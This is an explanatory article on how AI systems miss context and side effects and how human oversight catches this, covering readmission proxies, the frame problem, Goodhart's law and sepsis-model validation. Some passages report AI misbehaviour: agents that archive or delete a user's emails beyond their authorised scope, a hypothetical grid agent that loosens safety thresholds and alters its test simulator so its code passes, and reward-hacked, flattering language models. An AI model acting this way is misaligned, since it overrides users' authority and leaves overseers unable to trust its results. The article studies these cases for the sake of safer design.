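# How AI systems miss context and downstream consequences, and how human oversight can catch them

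## What the system is given and what it can miss

People give an artificial intelligence (AI) system data and an objective. The data are the records, messages and readings that it learns from or receives in use. The objective is the quantity that its builders train it, or its users tell it, to increase or reduce. A system can use its data well and meet its objective but still cause harm. A relevant fact may be missing from the data, the objective may omit something people value, or an effect may appear weeks later in another department. Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce such harm.

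### A hospital's call list

A hypothetical hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year, and its nurses have time to phone 2,000 of them after they go home. An AI system trained on several years of the hospital's records estimates each patient's probability of being readmitted to that same hospital within 30 days. The nurses call the patients with the highest estimates first and work down the list until they run out of time.

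The hospital staff want patients to recover at home, and they want someone to notice in time when a wound gets worse or a patient mixes up his tablets. The hospital uses readmission within 30 days as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for these goals, because its computers already record it. That number leaves out much of what matters to a good decision. Context means the facts about a situation that change what the right action is, whether or not the system receives them. It includes the fact that a patient lives alone, or that her telephone no longer works.

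A nurse uses the list to make her calls, and a man far down it waits with a fever until Monday. His wait is a downstream effect, a consequence of the system's output that comes about through other people, systems or later decisions.

Later the hospital adds an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as files, email or databases. This agent books and cancels appointments. Suppose it cancels a clinic visit to free a slot, and the patient's transport booking, which depends on the visit, lapses too. The lapse is a side effect, meaning a change the system causes that is neither part of its task nor counted in its objective.

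Systems like these can miss something in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

Sometimes an AI system misses a fact because nobody supplied it. Suppose a widower's daughter used to sort his tablets but moved abroad in March, and the database has no field for that. Two patients with identical records can therefore need very different things, and better statistics won't tell them apart. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a similar gap in self-driving cars in Boston. The cars were programmed not to hit obstacles, so they stopped for seagulls that would not move. The objective was sound, but the programming didn't include the fact that edging forward startles a gull into moving. The cars' makers later added it.

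In other cases the data include the relevant fact, but the objective gives it no weight. Suppose the hospital has every patient's address, and one woman lives an hour away, next door to a different hospital. If she gets worse, she will go there, and her readmission won't be counted. A well-fitted model will learn that patients with addresses like hers rarely come back, and will rank her low on the list. More records of the same kind will only make that ranking more accurate as a prediction of who returns to the original hospital. To help her, the hospital has to change what the system predicts or let someone overrule it.

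Some facts exist only after the system acts. Once ward staff learn that nurses will ring the risky patients on the list, they may shorten the talk they give at discharge. Records from before the launch could not contain that change, because the list itself would cause it. A careful person might guess at it beforehand, but could confirm it only by watching the wards.

Real failures combine these problems. If the hospital corrects the objective by counting readmissions to any hospital, it also needs the other hospital's records, which nobody has supplied.

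### The frame problem

More than half a century ago, artificial intelligence researchers ran into trouble with the obvious remedy, which is to list in advance everything that an action might affect. This difficulty is known as the frame problem.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the frame problem in 1969 while working out how a program could use formal logic to deduce the results of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules. Painting an object a certain colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a certain place puts it in that place. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, a person would conclude that there is a blue object in the garden, but the logic yields only that the object is in the garden. Neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour,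 so the program cannot deduce that the object is still blue.

One solution is to add a rule, called a frame axiom, for each property that each action does not change. Most actions change few properties, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N of these rules. A hospital agent with 40 actions and 500 database fields would need close to 20,000, nearly all of them obvious, such as the rule that cancelling an appointment does not change a patient's blood group. McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines the problem as how to avoid such a list.

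The solution was to assume by default that an action changes nothing except where there is evidence that it does. Defaults are hard to express in classical logic, because a default has to be withdrawn when an exception turns up, and in classical logic a new premise can never cancel an earlier conclusion. Researchers built other logics in which it can. The Stanford entry describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

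A program that assumes an action changes nothing else will sometimes be wrong. If a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it from a cupboard and updates only the cup's position, it will later look for the spoon in the cupboard. *Cognitive Wheels*, a 1984 essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, illustrates the problem with a story about a robot called R1, which has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this fact stored but failed to infer that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb with it.

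Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 finishes proving that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their next model, R2D1, sorts relevant implications from irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 sits outside the door, adding to a list of the thousands of implications it has decided to ignore.

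R2D1 has to consider each implication in order to dismiss it. Its designers can't decide in advance which implications will always be relevant, because relevance depends on the task. In the Stanford entry's example of taking the cup out of the cupboard, a robot making tea needs to register that the cup can now be filled, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to register that part of the shelf is now bare. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress in this: a machine must recognise the context to pick out the relevant features, but to recognise the context it must already have picked out some features as relevant.

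One reply is that people do no better in principle, since they often overlook consequences, including ones they could have worked out. Dennett grants this, and suggests that people stay out of trouble less by planning well than by remembering other people's mistakes and checking often as they go. A hospital can copy that method even though it can't list everything that might matter.

### What language models change

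Early planning programs started with only the knowledge of the world that a programmer wrote in. A large language model learns general knowledge from an enormous body of text, so nobody has to write it out as axioms. A current model asked about R1's plan will point out the bomb, and the hospital's agent doesn't need to be told that a cancelled slot may go to somebody else.

A system can have knowledge and still fail to use it at the right moment. Dennett remarked that "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless it can find the right piece of knowledge in time. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how language models reason about actions, found that models made the classical mistakes of failing to update an object's state, missing an indirect effect, and overlooking a condition that an action required. Newer models have since overtaken DeepSeek-V3, which did best in those tests, so the study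 is better evidence of the kinds of errors models make than of how common those errors are now.

AI systems have broad general knowledge, so what they miss is now more often specific to the situation. They may lack facts about the particular case, be unaware of limits on their authority that nobody stated, or fail to look or ask.

Facts about the case are easy to miss because nothing in the request shows that they have been left out. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates an ambiguous request, which has more than one reading, from an underspecified one, which is clear but lacks something needed to carry it out. Ambiguity tends to show in the wording. By contrast, an instruction to book a patient's follow-up for Tuesday morning is clear, but nothing in it indicates that she can't reach the hospital before eleven.

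Often the missing information was available to the agent. *ACCORD* (2026) sorted failed agent runs by whether the agent had the necessary information and overlooked it, or never acquired it before acting. The agent never acquired it in a sizeable minority of failures, 8 of 30 in one test environment and 11 of 30 in another. In one recurring pattern, the agent found the right note or record but did not read it, and based its next step on the contents it assumed.

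A system can also guess correctly, which hides the problem. *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) took office tasks and withheld some of the information, contradicted it, or buried it in distractions. On the easier tasks, 22.7 per cent of the successful results under these conditions relied on assumptions the agent had not confirmed, and someone who checked only the results would have passed them all.

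Missing limits on authority are even harder to notice, because the agent can still complete the task. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed different parts of an instruction and compared the results. Agents mostly failed to finish when the goal was missing. Without the restrictions, they finished about as often as with full instructions, but nearly always broke one of the restrictions that had been removed. This scoring is strict, since an agent can't knowingly follow a rule it hasn't seen, but the agents could have asked and seldom did.

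*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. By the time it gives her its suggestions, it has already archived some threads and deleted a few messages. She checks at once and finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions, so a test that looked only for damage would find none. But the agent exceeded its authorised scope, meaning the actions that the person who gave the task had allowed. In trials developed from 44 documented cases, agents exceeded their scope in about a fifth of runs. If a nurse asks the hospital's agent which follow-ups could move to next month, it could easily make the same mistake and move them.

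Asking the right question beforehand would have prevented this mistake. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes asking for a missing fact from asking for permission. An agent that asks which of two patients named Grant the nurse means needs a fact, while one that asks whether it may cancel Mr Grant's appointment already has the facts and needs her consent. Even a complete hospital database would not supply that consent.

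### Side effects and the people who watch for them

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects, the harm an agent does on the way to its goal, by seven properties: how severe the effect is, whether anyone can reverse it, whether the agent could have avoided it and still done the task, how often it occurs, whether it follows every time or only with some probability, whether the agent can observe it, and whether it prevents the agent from finishing. The lapsed transport booking is reversible if somebody spots it the same day. It also doesn't stop the agent from completing its own task, and side effects of that sort are typically difficult to identify at the design stage. Even an agent that can observe a side effect may not know that it matters. For example, it may register the scratch it made on a wall but have no information that people mind scratches.

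Somebody therefore has to be responsible for noticing what the system misses. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns and trains people to monitor the system and intervene. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. At the hospital, a nurse on the telephone may discover that the widower's daughter has left, but it takes an analyst looking at the totals to discover that patients from the far side of the county hardly ever appear on the nurse's list.

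Agents give human overseers more to check. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study of agents in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh observe that a user who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to reach that goal. Things can go wrong when the agent turns the goal into a plan and again when it turns the plan into actions. Being able to pause the agent is of little use unless the user can tell when to do so.

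Oversight follows a rough order. Before launch, people anticipate what the objective and data omit and what the system's actions might cause, and they test the system on cases that would expose those gaps. Since they cannot think of everything, they limit what it may do without approval and have a person review cases where human review helps. After launch, they monitor for unforeseen harm and correct it, which can mean stopping the system and repairing the damage. They also evaluate the oversight itself, because filling every oversight role does not guarantee that anyone will catch or correct a mistake.

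## Checking what the objective leaves out

The people responsible for a system can do an objective audit, which looks for omissions in the system's objective before anyone uses the system. They list what the affected people value and mark which items the objective counts. For each unmarked item, they ask how the system's score on the objective could improve while that item got worse. If they find a way, they add a constraint (a limit that the system or its users must respect) or a guard measure (a number that people watch but do not train the system to improve).

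The designers should not write the list alone. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, argue that developers should build predictive algorithms with the people those algorithms are likely to affect, who can supply historical context and advise on difficult ethical questions. At the hypothetical hospital, a nurse might add "fewer emergencies" to the list, and a patient's wife might add "not having to lift him on my own."

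An audit of the hospital's 30-day readmission objective might look like this:

| What people value | Does the objective count it? | How it could get worse while the objective improves | Constraint or guard measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not returning to this hospital | For 30 days only | Trouble arrives on day 31 | Readmissions within 90 days |
| Not needing any hospital | No | Calls go to people who would return here, and not to those who would go elsewhere | Readmissions to every hospital |
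| Surviving | No | A patient who dies at home never returns | All deaths within 30 days of discharge |
| Getting back in when ill | No, a return counts as a failure | Staff talk a sick patient out of coming back | Nurses must send in anyone with a danger sign |
| Support for people who live alone | No | Their calls go to patients with higher scores | Nurses choose 200 of the 2,000 patients themselves |

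Deaths at home are the most serious omission. In the training records, a man who died at home on the fifth day is labeled "not readmitted", just like a man who recovered. A model trained on those labels will give low scores to patients who resemble the man who died.

Suppose that in one group of 100 patients, 20 return to the hospital and the rest recover. In another group of 100, 8 return, 10 go to a different hospital and 4 die at home. A model that accurately predicts returns to the hospital scores the first group at 20 per cent and the second at 8 per cent, so the nurses call the first group, even though the second has 22 bad outcomes. The hospital can correct the label by counting all three outcomes, but its staff, rather than a model, then have to decide how much worse a death is than a readmission.

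### When cost stood in for need

An omission of this kind affected patients in the United States. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs. The tool used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the patient's costs for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

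The researchers obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so the scores understated Black patients' need for care relative to White patients'. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, a gap that Obermeyer and colleagues trace to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients.

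To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the label, which is the quantity a model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the total-cost model.

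Doctors could have corrected the scores but changed little. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that enrolled people at random within each band of the score. The difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9 per cent.

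The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They tested this label on existing records, so the result doesn't show how patients fared under a corrected tool.

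*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost label would have passed a conventional validity test, because cost is easy to measure and predicts the use of care well. An audit of the objective instead checks whether the proxy means the same thing for everyone. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes a similar check, on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Its developers tried the checklist on 30-day readmission models.

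Audits have also found unequal accuracy in other medical models. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that models predicting deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse for poorer populations. It also notes that the field had no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking the models hospitals already use.

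The hospital should also learn from the cost study that programmes like this assume the patients at greatest risk will benefit most from help. A man certain to return for planned surgery has a high risk of readmission, but a telephone call can't lower it. The hospital's score ranks patients by risk. To find out whom a call helps, the hospital would need to compare similar patients who did and didn't get one.

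### Goodhart's law

Unlike the cost label, which was wrong from the start, other proxies begin as good guides and fail because people or machines pursue them. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when somebody uses them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Under Campbell's law, which may be older, the more a social statistic influences decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

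*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal. One of them, regressional failure, comes from noise and affects every inexact proxy. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, the cases with the highest proxy values tend to have large errors as well as high goal values. When the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a case 10 points above average on the proxy can be expected to be only 5 points above average on the goal. Some patients are at the top of the hospital's list because of chance variation in their records, but calling from the top of the list is still better than calling patients at random.

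Extremal failure happens when somebody pushes a proxy outside the range where it was reliable. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings stop tracking the damage. The hospital might cut readmissions from 15 to 12 per cent by caring for people better, but if the rate fell to 2 per cent, it would more likely be because the hospital was turning sick people away.

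In causal failure, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't improve the goal. For example, a teacher can raise test scores by altering them, without teaching students anything, and a hospital can lower its readmission rate by recording returning patients as "under observation", without improving their health. The same can happen when a language model is trained against a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Approval can be a misleading proxy in a similar way, as it was when a 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users.

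Adversarial failure involves other people with aims of their own. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them to collect it. If the hospital paid ward managers a bonus for low readmissions, some might steer frail patients to the hospital across the county.

### A model of an incomplete objective

These mechanisms explain how a proxy can fail, but they don't show that it must. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions any incomplete objective eventually does harm.

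In the model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. The person's utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so each improvement brings C closer to that limit. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

The person can describe only J of these L attributes, where J < L. The system receives a proxy utility, Ũ, which depends only on those J attributes and increases with each of them. From some initial state, the system changes the world step by step, passing only through possible states, and drives Ũ towards its highest reachable value, or upwards without bound if there is no limit.

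Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles at some end state e, every attribute k that the proxy leaves out finishes at its floor (eₖ = bₖ).

The proof is by contradiction. If some omitted attribute k were above its floor in the final state e, lowering k by a small amount ε would leave Ũ unchanged, because Ũ does not depend on k. It would also lower C, which would make room to raise some proxy attribute j by a small amount δ. The new state would be possible and have a higher Ũ, so e could not have been the final state.

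Reaching the floor isn't always a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 identifies when it is a disaster. Optimisation is "u-costly" if pushing the proxy to its limit brings true utility down to u or lower. The theorem is an equivalence between two statements:

- For every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every u, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

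Compact here means closed and bounded, so the states that are both possible and good enough do not extend to infinity. Loosely, a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. Since u has no lower bound, low enough floors allow a loss of any size.

The proof considers the set of possible states with utility of at least u. If the set is empty, utility is already below u. Otherwise, because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest Ũ in the set. From that state, the same trade slightly lowers an omitted attribute and raises a proxy attribute. If the floor permits this, the result is a possible state with an even higher Ũ. A system that pushes Ũ to its limit must therefore leave the set, and outside it utility is below u.

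Conversely, if the set is not compact, some attribute can go to infinity while utility stays at u or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this to construct a proxy that the system can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to at least u.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, because users' attention and screen space are limited. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero:

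| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 6.8 | 6.8 | 2 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every stage, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. In the last stage, the proxy gains about half a point while utility loses more than three. The floor at zero is necessary in this example because squaring turns −5 into 25, so a negative attribute would use up room instead of freeing it.

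### How far the theorems reach

The theorems assume that the system never stops optimising. Had it stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5), the incomplete proxy would only have helped. Experiments with reward models show a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that they knew the true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the gold score in their experiments first rose and then fell as training moved the language model further from its original behaviour. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want is enough to build a proxy that helps, as long as the system's capability is limited enough.

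The attributes must also compete. While there is spare capacity, they can all improve at once, and one action can improve several. For example, a call that catches an infected wound may prevent both a readmission and a death. But at the hospital they do compete, because calling one patient means not calling another.

The harm also depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall, and people can sometimes set a higher minimum. Suppose a rule in the recommendation example keeps diversity and well-being at 4 or above. The system then ends at about (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4), with a utility of 19.7 instead of 14.1. The constraints in an objective audit can work this way even if nobody knows the ideal balance.

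Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) add a condition about extreme errors in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's Law*. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the proxy's error. They then select only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and raise m. If G and ξ are both normally distributed, extreme values are very rare. They call this case benign when G also varies more than ξ, because the average of G among the selected cases then keeps rising in proportion to m, even though the correlation between M and G fades.

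In their other case, very large gaps are much more common and tend to occur where G is small. Raising the threshold then mostly selects cases with large gaps, so the average of G among the selected cases falls towards zero. An earlier paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), assumed that the gap was independent of the goal. It too found that optimisation became harmful when extreme gaps were sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal.

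A proxy can agree with the goal in most cases and still select the worst output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible outputs whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third output is rare before training, so reward and acceptability are positively correlated overall. Training for the highest reward still favours the third output, even though it is the least acceptable.

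*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors are harmless or even helpful in a common training method, including some that change which behaviour ranks higher. A proxy should be judged by how it performs in use, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating it under the selection pressure it will face. A good correlation across all 10,000 patients is therefore weak evidence for the hospital's proxy. The hospital should check whether the patients just above the cut-off are in more need than those just below it.

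Marklund and colleagues doubt that designers of highly capable systems can avoid these problems by specifying the objective more fully, if the objective is fixed and scores only outcomes. In their model, a safe objective needs roughly as much information as it takes to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed as fallbacks. Fallbacks are needed because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest the total could be millions or billions of terabytes.

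That estimate depends on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. In a second version of the theorem, knowledge carries over within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human values are more regular than either version assumes, so the estimate probably overstates how much a designer must supply.

The electricity grid example is persuasive even without the number. An agent maintains the grid's software and scores well if there are few outages and its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An audit might have caught both tricks, and a designer can forbid any trick somebody has thought of, but can't list them all in advance.

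### Updating the objective and limiting impact

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In the first, a person inspects the world at regular intervals and gives the system a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the system off. This does not help against a system that destroys much of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, because the damage comes before the next inspection. With such a system, no strategy guarantees a better result than switching it off immediately, which gains nothing. They therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces omitted attributes only as far as improving the proxy requires.

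The person then chooses which attributes to put in the proxy by ranking their sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the utility an attribute adds for each unit of room it takes up. By Theorem 3, if the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, small efficient gains in the proxy are also gains in utility. The person ranks the attributes again after each small change. In the recommendation example, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so revenue and engagement rank first when they are at 2. The four sensitivities become equal when every attribute is at 5, and the person stops the system there because utility is as high as it can be.

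The second remedy is to limit impact by making the system leave every omitted attribute as it was. If the proxy scores the remaining attributes as the person would, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility, but there may be little left to gain. At the start of the example, diversity and well-being take up about 92 of the 100 units, and (2, 2) is already the best use of the other 8, so utility stays at 17.6.

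Combining the two works better. At each inspection, the person puts only the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the system holds the other attributes fixed. The system trades revenue against diversity until both reach 5, then does the same with engagement and well-being, and utility again reaches 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state if utility and the constraint meet some further conditions on their shape.

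Both remedies are harder to carry out than to prove. Nobody has a complete list of attributes to hold fixed, so researchers have tried formulas that penalise impact in general. Updating the objective works only if people can observe what the proxy omits and respond as fast as the system changes the world. If the hospital retrains its model every week but receives death records once a quarter, patients could be dying at home for months before anyone has grounds to change the objective.

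## Checking what the data leave out

A better objective helps little if the system never receives the facts it needs. Someone can find the missing facts by comparing what the system receives with what a competent person on the spot knows. At the hypothetical hospital, an analyst gives an experienced nurse a list of 30 patients who are about to go home and asks her to pick six to call. She picks them before seeing the system's scores and names the facts that decided each choice. The analyst then checks whether the system receives those facts.

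Suppose she picks a man because he couldn't repeat back the instructions for his new tablets, and the database has no field for that. She may be wrong that it matters, but the analyst can learn from her choice where to look. The outcomes of a few hundred patients like him would show whether the hospital should add a field for it.

Local staff can also explain what the recorded data mean. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a set of pneumonia records that recorded a heart rate of zero for 91 per cent of patients. Zero meant that nobody had measured the heart rate or that staff had assumed it was normal.

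Next, the hospital validates the system on its own patients. For some months, the system scores every patient but the hospital hides the scores from staff, because acting on them would change the outcomes the analyst is trying to measure. She then compares the scores with what happened to the patients.

She repeats the comparison for each subgroup, such as patients over 80 or those who need an interpreter. Her estimates for small groups are uncertain. If 30 patients in a group return to the hospital and the system had placed 24 of them on the call list, its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) for that group is 80 per cent. With only 30 cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 63 to 90 per cent.

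### When past treatment hides risk

Complete records can still mislead, because they show how patients fared with the treatment they received. In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

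A more accurate model would not have helped. Suppose that 20 of every 100 asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, that intensive care cuts this to 5, and that 11 of every 100 other patients die. A perfectly calibrated model would put the risk at 5 per cent for asthmatics and 11 per cent for everyone else. But the project was meant to identify patients who could safely stay at home, and the data don't show the 20 per cent risk for asthmatics at home because those patients received intensive care. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that the same pneumonia model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

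The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers rejected the network because, although they knew how to correct it for asthma, they couldn't inspect it for other errors of the same kind. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment that made them look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression because they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

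Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up separate scores for 46 features and a few pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect each score as a graph. Asthma again appeared to protect patients, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the researchers in the 1990s missed the chest-pain pattern because their rule-based system produced no rule about it.

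The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried. Interpreting it still takes someone who knows how the hospital treats patients, and larger models are harder to interpret. A similar model for 30-day readmission had more than 4,000 terms. It gave a lower risk of readmission to patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year, many of whom were dialysis patients who received regular care at those visits. Our hypothetical hospital could reasonably put such patients low on its call list. But if a manager cut their visits because their scores were low, he would be taking away the care that explained those scores.

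### When equally accurate models behave differently

Any accurate model trained on the pneumonia records would tend to learn the asthma pattern. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines a different problem, in which the data don't determine what a model will learn. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases (cases similar to the training data that the developers kept out of training). Those models may behave differently in other settings.

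Suppose a model scores patients as

score = w₁ × (abnormal kidney test) + w₂ × (blood taken at night),

where each item in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. Suppose also that in the training hospital, staff take blood at night from exactly the patients whose kidney tests are abnormal. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give the same scores, and no test on that hospital's patients can tell (1, 0) from (0, 1). If another hospital takes everyone's blood at night, the first model still works, but the second flags every patient.

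D'Amour and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in real records. They trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury, using data on 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The models differed only in the type of network unit and in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. All 15 did about equally well on the ordinary test. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the gaps between the models widened. Even two models that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions on the altered records, and the changes were mostly for different patients or at different times.

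The researchers also trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The models' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not used in their training data.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss these differences, so D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the intended use. One kind compares a model's performance across subgroups, and another uses data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as photographs from a new camera. A third changes a single detail in one case. For example, the hospital's analyst could change the hour of a blood test in a patient's record and check whether the score changes when it shouldn't.

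The results apply only to the model tested. If the supplier retrains it, even on the same data, the hospital should run the tests again. The repair may not reduce performance much. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test.

### When the place of use is different

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it is used on. A new hospital, for example, may have sicker patients, older equipment or different habits of ordering tests, and it may define the predicted outcome differently.

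Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, built the Epic Sepsis Model to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to a summary by the NHLBI, a US government health institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, or 67 per cent. It still sent alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalisations, and only 12 per cent of alerts were correct, according to Patient Safety Solutions.

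Differences between hospitals explain only part of this gap. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. He considered Epic's definition, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and not meaningful to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so a model can look accurate by following that suspicion while giving little useful warning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first model's AUC at other sites ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

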